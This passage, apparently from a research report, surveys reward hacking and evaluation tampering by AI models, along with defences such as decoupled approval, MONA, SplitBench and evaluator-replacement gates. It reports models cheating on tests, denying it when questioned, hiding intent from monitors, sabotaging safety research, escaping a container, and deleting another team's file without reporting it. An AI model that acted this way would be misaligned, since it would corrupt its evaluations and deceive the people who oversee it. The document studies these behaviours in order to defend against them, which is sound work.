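Both experiments concern tampering within a task, but training that rewards cheating can also change a model's behaviour more widely. In a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat. They then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments from the company's real training where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and its scores for misaligned behaviour began to rise on all six of the researchers' chosen evaluations at about the point when it first cheated successfully in more than 2% of attempts. A comparison run used the same environments but discouraged cheating.

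In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) lists deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research among the behaviours that increased. Further training on human preferences removed the problem from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation could therefore have concluded that the training had worked.

This result doesn't fit easily into Wang and Huang's model, in which the agent is motivated only by its score and by aims it shares with the principal. Sabotaging safety research earned no reward in the coding environments, so maximising the score there would not explain why the model learned to do it. Rewarding the model for cheating seems to have changed its other dispositions. If so, two models with equal budgets and skill could differ in how readily they tamper because one had cheated successfully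 in training.

The synthetic documents taught the model about the loopholes in advance, so the experiment measures the consequences of learning to cheat but not how often a model would discover the loopholes by itself.

Anthropic also found a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer tells the model that exploiting the loophole is acceptable, so the model is following instructions when it exploits it. This reduced the spread from exploiting the loophole to other misbehaviour. Rogero notes that the reason this works is poorly understood and that later work has found gaps in the method. The model can go on exploiting the loophole while the wider effects shrink, so the meaning of the act in context seems to matter as well as the reward.

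Related evidence comes from *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, which reports that models trained on examples of fairly harmless cheating became more willing to cheat in tasks where cheating required serious harm and evading oversight. The post cautions that the models may have recognised some of the tests.

### Rates for the most capable models

The highest hacking rate comes from a test in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for any language model to beat fairly, and gave it access to the file that stored the board. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs and never won normally. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

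Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks in which the model searches a simulated system for hidden strings. It defined cheating as any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to reach the goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a similar rate, 14.1%, for OpenAI's older GPT-5.4. Questioning the models afterwards did not reliably detect cheating, because they often failed to admit it. They described it as wrong less than half the time.

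The same model can behave very differently in different tests. In an evaluation by the research organisation METR, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, often by trying to obtain the grading criteria. In BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic documented 18 runs in which the same model worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the encoded answers, which it found twice. Rogero gives both cases, along with an audit by the coding company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. An AI model carried out the audit and judged that in 63% of the successful solutions, Opus had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

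Each of these percentages includes behavior other than tampering. Editing the chess file changes the evidence of who is winning. A coding agent that finds a published fix doesn't change the evaluation system, but its score is misleading because the test assumed the agent would have to solve the problem itself.

### The newest models

In December 2026, several news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table combines figures from both sources.

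| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The fall from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 is a useful comparison because both belong to the same line of models. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate is uncertain but probably lower than Opus 5's. The fall between Google's models is larger, from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 8.0% and 19.5% for the Gemini 4 models. But Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, so the models in that comparison differ in type as well as age.

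Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, achieving the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent told to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. The deletion was harmful, but the agent didn't tamper with its evaluation. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

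In tests by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%, whereas Gray Swan found a rate of 4.1% for both. The choice of scenarios can therefore change both the measured rates and whether two models look equally honest.

Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of peralice's environments, and most of the cases came from two of them. In those cases, the model had misreported its own solution, though peralice at first suspected a grader error. The numbers it reported differed only slightly from those in its code, but enough to change what the solution did. On a separate programming task with a known scoring flaw, Fable 5.2 moved work outside the timed part of the program. peralice tentatively concluded from this small set of tests that the model lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. The sharp improvement seemed to apply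 only to certain recognisable loopholes.

If that is right, developers have made more progress against blatant cheating than against subtler kinds. The low rates are still encouraging for the planted situations they cover. But the same model cheated much less when a line in the prompt identified the environment as a benchmark, so its rate in ordinary use may be higher.

### Why these rates do not locate a threshold

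The capability threshold in the repaired model applies to one agent whose budget grows. If all language models had the same threshold, weak ones would never tamper and strong ones often would. The published rates don't follow that pattern. Agents built on TinyLlama edited their evaluators, while GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, cheated in 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs.

The conjecture could still be true, because different models can have very different thresholds, but this rules out using general capability alone to predict which models will tamper. Direct comparisons also give conflicting results. According to Rogero, Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench study found the same, except for Anthropic's Claude models. On SpecBench, a test of long coding jobs, more capable models cheated less. METR found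 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

The exceptions follow developers, which suggests that training practices matter. Gray Swan's ranking also suggests this, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic have all seven of the lowest rates. Safety training may teach a model to refuse an obvious opportunity to cheat even when cheating would raise its score. In the economic model, this could appear as a lower reliance on the score, λ, which raises the threshold steeply. But developers also train models for capability, and Thaman associates additional reinforcement learning with higher rates of cheating. A new model's rate therefore reflects two kinds of training that may have opposite effects.

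A model's test results can change with what it can access, even if the model itself stays the same. In the experiment by Atinafu and Cohen, a scripted attacker succeeded every time until both routes to a false score were closed, after which it never succeeded. For ordinary agents, locking the evaluator was enough. If a newer model produces fewer false scores, its testers may have protected the evaluator better. A newer model can also produce more false scores because it has a web browser and a command line, which let it reach answer keys that an older model without them could not.

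Palisade's chess test shows why solvability also matters. In the repaired model, the threshold falls as tasks get harder, and it is close to zero when honest effort is nearly useless. An agent that cares about winning then has reason to cheat at almost any budget large enough to carry out the hack. The difference between 36% for o1-preview and 88% for o3 may come from o3's greater skill at finding or carrying out the hack, its stronger drive to win, or both. It can't come from a difference in how much honest play helps, because neither model had a realistic chance of beating Stockfish. Thaman's results fit this pattern, since some models that were honest on standard tasks cheated on harder variants.

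Published cheating rates also depend on how much cheating the researchers catch. Suppose an older model cheats in 20% of runs and the detector catches 90% of them, while a newer model cheats in 30% and the detector catches 40%. The published rates would be 18% and 12%, and the newer model would look more honest. Gabor and colleagues compared three detectors on coding tasks: hidden tests, an AI judge and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. Ambiguous cases are harder, and a more capable model may produce more of them.

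Reading a model's reasoning exposes only some of its cheating. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, so a monitor that looked for such statements would have missed the other 28%. Using the monitor's output as a training signal can make cheating harder to detect. Rogero cites work in which models trained this way learned to write reasoning that concealed their intentions and continued to cheat.

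### An experiment that varies only the budget

The test outlined earlier gives one model larger and larger budgets of computing steps for the same task. The researchers would keep its parameters and instructions fixed and tell it how many steps it has. Because the model stays the same, safety training can't explain any difference in its behavior between budgets.

The honest score on the task must keep rising with effort across the whole range of budgets, but by less each time. Reducing the running time of a large program might work. The researchers would first close every route to tampering and measure the honest score at each budget, to learn how quickly the returns to work diminish and to confirm that the task is solvable throughout.

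The researchers would then open one artificial loophole that adds a fixed number of points for a fixed number of steps. A file in the model's folder should describe the loophole, because otherwise a larger budget would also give the model more time to find it. To record its use, they could follow *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), which plants loopholes in coding and command-line tasks so that software can detect when a model exploits them, without a judge interpreting the transcript. That benchmark also varies how much the prompt reveals about a loophole, but the proposed experiment would keep this the same at every budget. In a separate set of runs, the researchers would instruct the model to use the loophole, to check that it can do so equally well with a small budget and a large one.

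A second version of the experiment would use a loophole that lets the agent fix the score at a certain value by spending part of its budget once. The table shows the predicted share of the budget that the agent spends on tampering, based on the earlier coding example with λ = 0.5.

| Budget | Loophole adds 0.5 points per unit | Loophole adds 1 point per unit | Loophole fixes the score at 20 for 4 units |
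|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| 40 | 50% | 88% | 10% |
| 160 | 88% | 97% | 0% |

Researchers running a real experiment would have to set the budgets from the measured returns to work, but the additive and fixed-score patterns are easy to tell apart.

Comparing the first two columns of predictions also avoids the need to know λ. Doubling the yield of tampering cuts the threshold from 20 to 5 in this example, and the threshold would fall to a quarter of its value whatever λ was. The factor depends on how fast the returns to work diminish, which the researchers would already have measured. If the model began to tamper at a certain budget, but that budget didn't change when tampering became more productive, the result would be evidence against the economic explanation.

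The researchers should measure the rate of tampering per step and the share of the budget that goes into it, because the share of runs with any tampering can rise with the budget even if the model never weighs whether tampering is worthwhile. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of using the loophole at each step, regardless of its budget. It would tamper at least once in about 10% of runs with 10 steps and 63% of runs with 100 steps. The researchers would also need many runs at low budgets, since seeing no tampering in 300 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

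If a model never tampers at any budget, the result is ambiguous, because the model might give the score little weight or might have recognised an obvious test. Repeating the experiment with a copy trained to exploit its tests, like the Redwood Research models described earlier, would test whether the set-up can detect tampering by a model inclined to tamper. Varying the description of the environment would help show whether the model behaves differently when the environment looks like a test. Comparing versions of one model from before and after safety training would show how far that training moves the threshold, provided their skill at the task stayed similar.

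The same runs could test the second conjecture if the researchers also scored the model with an evaluator it couldn't reach. Above the threshold, this score should level off if the yield of tampering is constant, and fall if the yield grows with the budget.

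## Keeping an evaluation trustworthy, and letting it change safely

An evaluator that the model can't reach would be useful in training as well as in experiments. Contract theory's remedy is to weaken the incentive, which reduces tampering but also good work. Several other designs keep the full incentive and try to restore one of the assumptions that tampering breaks.

### Judging an action other than the one taken

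The fixed model assumes that the score depends only on the quality of the work. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, accept that an agent may falsify its score, and restore the assumption only for the average training update. Their agents learn from approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is once its later consequences are taken into account. Each round of training has four steps:

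1. The agent samples an action from its current policy. It also samples a second action, the query, from the same policy and independently of the first.
2. The agent carries out the first action, which may tamper with the feedback.
3. The supervisor rates the query, and the agent receives that rating, d, with any corruption that the first action caused.
4. The training algorithm makes the query more or less likely, depending on d.

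The update is

η · d · ∇ log p(query)

This is the REINFORCE formula given earlier without the baseline, and with the query in place of the action that the agent took. Suppose tampering adds an amount c to the rating, whatever the query was. The average update is then proportional to

E[approval · ∇ log p(query)] + E[c] · E[∇ log p(query)]

The second term splits into a product because the agent chose the two actions independently. The last factor in that product is zero because the probabilities of all possible queries always add up to one, so any changes in them cancel out. The second term is therefore zero, which leaves only the honest term.

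For example, suppose an agent works half the time and tampers the other half. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering. The table gives each action's average rating under three kinds of tampering.

| Effect of tampering | Ordinary approval: work, tampering | Decoupled approval: work, tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to any rating | 1, 10 | 6, 5 |
| Replaces any rating with 10 | 1, 10 | 5.5, 5 |
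| Adds 10 only to ratings of tampering | 1, 10 | 1, 5 |

The proof covers only the first row. In the second row, decoupling still favours work, but by half as much. If the replacement were permanent, no further approval would reach the agent and it would stop learning. Decoupling fails in the third row, which might describe an agent that persuades its supervisor that tampering is good. Even there, decoupling favours tampering only if the agent already tampers more than a tenth of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee could extend to such cases if the agent rarely tampers, but they haven't proved it.

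They also assume that the supervisor's approval is accurate. This is demanding, because the supervisor has to foresee the consequences of an action that nobody took.

They tested the method in a 3D simulation in which an agent collects apples. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
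|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on a reward it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the fall in tampering, the part from 78% to 18%, came before decoupling. That part is hard to interpret because the approval came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, which gave those agents a much better-informed supervisor than the ordinary agent had. The fall from 18% to 6% is better evidence for decoupling. A second pair of agents, which used a different learning algorithm, showed a similar fall from 26% to 12%.

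The penalty failed even though the detector had looked excellent beforehand, flagging 98% of episodes from an ordinary agent. The agent trained against the detector learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes.

### Rewarding one step at a time

The approval agent without decoupling tampered only when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples. It had no reason to look for them, because training rewarded each action only for the approval it immediately received. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", develops this idea for language models.

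An ordinary agent at step i learns to maximise the reward for that step plus the discounted rewards for all later steps:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Under MONA, it learns to maximise

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

In MONA, the approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful a step will be later. This restores the assumption that the number of evaluated dimensions and their weights are constant, but only within a single step. The agent can still change how its later steps are scored, but doing so adds nothing to its current reward. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function, whereas MONA leaves future rewards out of training.

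Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. So it may still try to mislead the overseer about the present step.

One experiment with MONA lets the agent influence its own evaluation. A model first writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code and is rewarded if the code passes those tests. The reward for the first step depends on whether the tests are correct, not on whether they are thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, so its reward was high and its code was poor. Training with MONA on the same feedback led to lower reward but better code, as measured by a separate set of tests.

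In another experiment, a model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. A monitor penalised any discussion of nationality in the rewritten text, even implicit discussion. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the text, and the monitor almost never caught it. Under MONA, the model didn't learn to do this, and it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still only hinted. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that monitoring caused the concealment, though it is good evidence that the rewriting and decision steps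 had become coordinated.

MONA's drawback is that the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see. Suppose a step loses 1 point now and brings 5 points later. An agent in ordinary training can discover this by trial and error. A MONA agent learns to take the step only if the overseer's approval for it exceeds the approval for the alternatives by more than 1. AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol baffled leading Go players, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. They don't recommend the method for current systems, because they think those systems can do only limited harm. The drawback matters less when the score is a poor measure of what people want, as in the programming experiment, where the strategies that MONA failed to learn were mostly bad.

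MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting the evaluation in a single step, for example by giving a flattering answer or writing a program that hard-codes the expected test results. Developers can shorten the steps until an overseer can judge each one, but this may be difficult with a very capable agent.

Approval can become less safe when an overseer tries to improve it by watching what happens after each step. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the task and used its result as the approval. The hints about nationality came back, because the agent could now earn approval by influencing the frozen model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces a third experiment, in which an agent can block the camera that counts its boxes. It adds several kinds of learned approval to study how the protection changes as approval depends more on outcomes.

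### Keeping the answers out of the agent's reach

Both methods change what the agent learns from the evaluation, but the agent can still tamper with it. Separating the agent from the evaluation more directly restores the assumption that the agent can't change how it is evaluated. Atinafu and Cohen did this by scoring agents with a clean copy of the evaluation program. But a grader usually has to run the agent's code, which can interfere with the tests.

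Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, describe SplitBench, which separates running the tests from judging the results. In one task, an agent adds a feature to a small programming language so that it can pick out every second letter of a word. SplitBench grades the work as follows:

1. The agent works in its own environment, which then shuts down.
2. SplitBench copies the files that the agent was supposed to change into a fresh environment.
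3. A trusted program outside that environment, called the Oracle, sends in a test input such as "abcdef".
4. The agent's code runs on the input and returns an output.
5. The Oracle compares the output with the expected answer, "ace", which never enters the environment where the agent's code runs.

The Oracle requires a value, not a report that the test passed, so a false report has no effect. Each test or group of related tests runs in a fresh environment, so it can't affect the next one.

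AI agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks in two existing benchmarks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 per task. Most of the other 22 depended on something SplitBench can't grade, such as a running server or a speed target. Houlamy and colleagues then graded the same files with SplitBench and with the original graders, and the results matched in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In another 12, the agent had altered the test files or added faulty ones, and SplitBench ignores both kinds of change.

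SplitBench can agree with the original grader and still be wrong, because it inherits any weakness in the original tests. To look for weaknesses, Houlamy and colleagues asked an AI agent to pass each task without solving it. Of the 360 attempts, the model's own safeguards stopped 53. SplitBench rejected 84% of the completed attempts when the agent knew only the general design, and 75% when it could also read the grading code.

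| Why an unsolved task passed | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Weak tests in the original benchmark | 47 |
| Answers that were already public | 12 |
| Right outputs without the requested implementation | 3 |
| Mistake in converting the task | 2 |
| Flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 |

The weak tests were spread over 34 of the 180 tasks. In the fixed model's terms, SplitBench keeps the evaluated dimensions constant but doesn't add any. These results suggest a limit to Wang and Huang's advice to put robustness before coverage near the capability threshold, because a secure grader with poor coverage would still be easy to game.

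The zero in the last row is encouraging but not conclusive. The same model, Claude Opus 5.5, converted the tasks, reviewed the conversions and attacked them, so it may have missed the same problems each time. Its reviews missed the two conversion mistakes, which Houlamy and colleagues think a careful human reader would have noticed. The design also depends on the barriers between environments holding, and agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 escaped from a container.

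SplitBench gives the agent no feedback. If a developer used the same design to calculate training rewards, each reward would reveal a little about the hidden answers, and a model that trained on the same task many times might learn them without ever seeing them. The developer would probably need to replace the hidden answers regularly.

### Replacing the evaluator during a search

A secure evaluator can still become useless if agents become too capable for it to judge. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves its evaluators along with its agents. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps an archive of programs that a language model repeatedly edits. Each entry contains agents that do tasks, such as writing papers, and evaluators that judge their work, such as paper reviewers. An editing agent, called the meta-agent, can change both.

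The system restores the assumption of a fixed evaluation for one period at a time:

1. At the start of a period, it freezes one evaluator, which judges all the agents' work until the period ends.
2. Meanwhile, it tests rival evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with independent answers. For paper reviewers, the anchor consists of papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it has a higher score on the anchor.
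4. After a replacement, the system deletes every result that depended on the old evaluator and keeps the rest.

The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of a probability distribution fitted to the results. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets about 0.64, while one right on 85 of 100 gets about 0.78. This makes it harder for an evaluator to win by luck on a few examples.

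In a run that kept the same reviewer as its evaluator throughout, the paper writer improved until the reviewer accepted all 75 of its papers in the validation set. The score could then no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one.

The main results compare the system with a similar search that keeps its evaluators fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the new system's best agent solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks and the baseline's best agent solved 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks out of 28. On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166, though the new system needed less computation. For writing papers, average acceptance by four AI reviewers rose from 21.8% to 38.8% with a similar amount of search. No human experts judged the generated papers, so it isn't clear how much better they were.

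The evaluators may also have contributed little to the DeepSWE result. The search produced its winning agent after three replacements, and every reviewer before the final one approved more than 80% of the failing code it reviewed. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. Work on the reviewer may instead have improved the programmer directly, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts that the two shared.

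### What protects the check

The anchor now does the evaluator's old job, so the whole system depends on keeping the anchor trustworthy. Three precautions protect it. The meta-agent can't edit the program that calculates the scores. It sees results on training examples, but never on the validation examples used to choose between evaluators. The existing evaluator plays no part in choosing its replacement. These precautions are sensible, but an adversarial test like the one Houlamy and colleagues ran would show how well they work against an agent that tries to get around them.

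Iacob and colleagues also prove that if every estimate is within 3 percentage points of the evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, a replacement can lower that accuracy by at most 6 points. The guarantee doesn't cover work unlike the examples in the anchor.

An evaluator can do well on the anchor and still be too lenient towards the agents it has to judge. The most accurate of the four paper reviewers, which came from the baseline search, agreed with human decisions on 88% of held-out human-written papers. It accepted 45% of those papers, but between 64% and 86% of the papers the AI writers produced. Some of the AI papers may have been good, but the other three reviewers accepted far fewer of them.

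To remedy this, after each replacement the system collects the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewards new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of those from the system's own writers, and it agreed with human decisions 80% of the time. Similar acceptance rates don't prove that the reviewer is accurate, though. Nobody had judged whether the collected papers were bad, so a reviewer would have lost credit for correctly accepting a good one.

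### What a gate can guarantee

Any system that improves itself needs a procedure for deciding which changes to accept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls this procedure a gate and examines whether it can be sound, meaning that it accepts only real improvements, and complete, meaning that it accepts all of them.

They prove that no gate has both properties under these assumptions:

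- The gate is a computer program that always finishes.
- It must be right about every possible pair of an existing agent and a proposed replacement.
- Agents are programs that can run for any length of time, and a proposed agent can contain a copy of the gate.
- The true score depends only on what a program does, and some programs score higher than others.

The proof constructs a program that defeats the gate. Suppose the existing agent outputs 0, and an agent that outputs 1 would be better. The proposed agent runs the gate on itself and chooses its output based on the result. If the gate accepts the proposed agent, the agent outputs 0, so the gate has accepted an agent that is no better. If the gate rejects it, the agent outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

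The result also holds for a gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and for a gate that makes random choices and is wrong at most a third of the time. Keeping the gate secret could stop an agent from constructing the program that defeats it, but the gate would still be wrong about that program.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the first part of this result is close to a classical theorem in computability. The result is worst-case, so it doesn't imply that a gate will often fail in practice. Real gates also use time limits. With a time limit and a finite list of proposals, a gate can run every candidate and compare the results. The program that defeats the gate no longer works, because running the gate would take it past the limit. The gate is then sound and complete, but only for performance within the time limit.

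That restriction can hide a steady decline. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, but too slowly to finish any within the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. A gate that compares measured scores accepts every update. After five updates, the score has risen to 5, but the agent can solve only five of the original ten tasks. This happens without any tampering. Speed is an evaluated dimension here and slow, correct work is not, so the distortion in the fixed model repeats over several rounds. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing the agent with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

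A developer could instead accept only updates that come with a machine-checked proof of improvement. This rule never accepts a bad update if the proof system is sound and the true score is stated correctly, but it rejects infinitely many good ones.

The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program of the kind they describe. This exception doesn't cover the anchor in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, even where people supplied the answers, because looking up stored human judgements is still something a program does. For the exception to apply, people would have to judge new work as it arrives and be able to tell whether it is any good.
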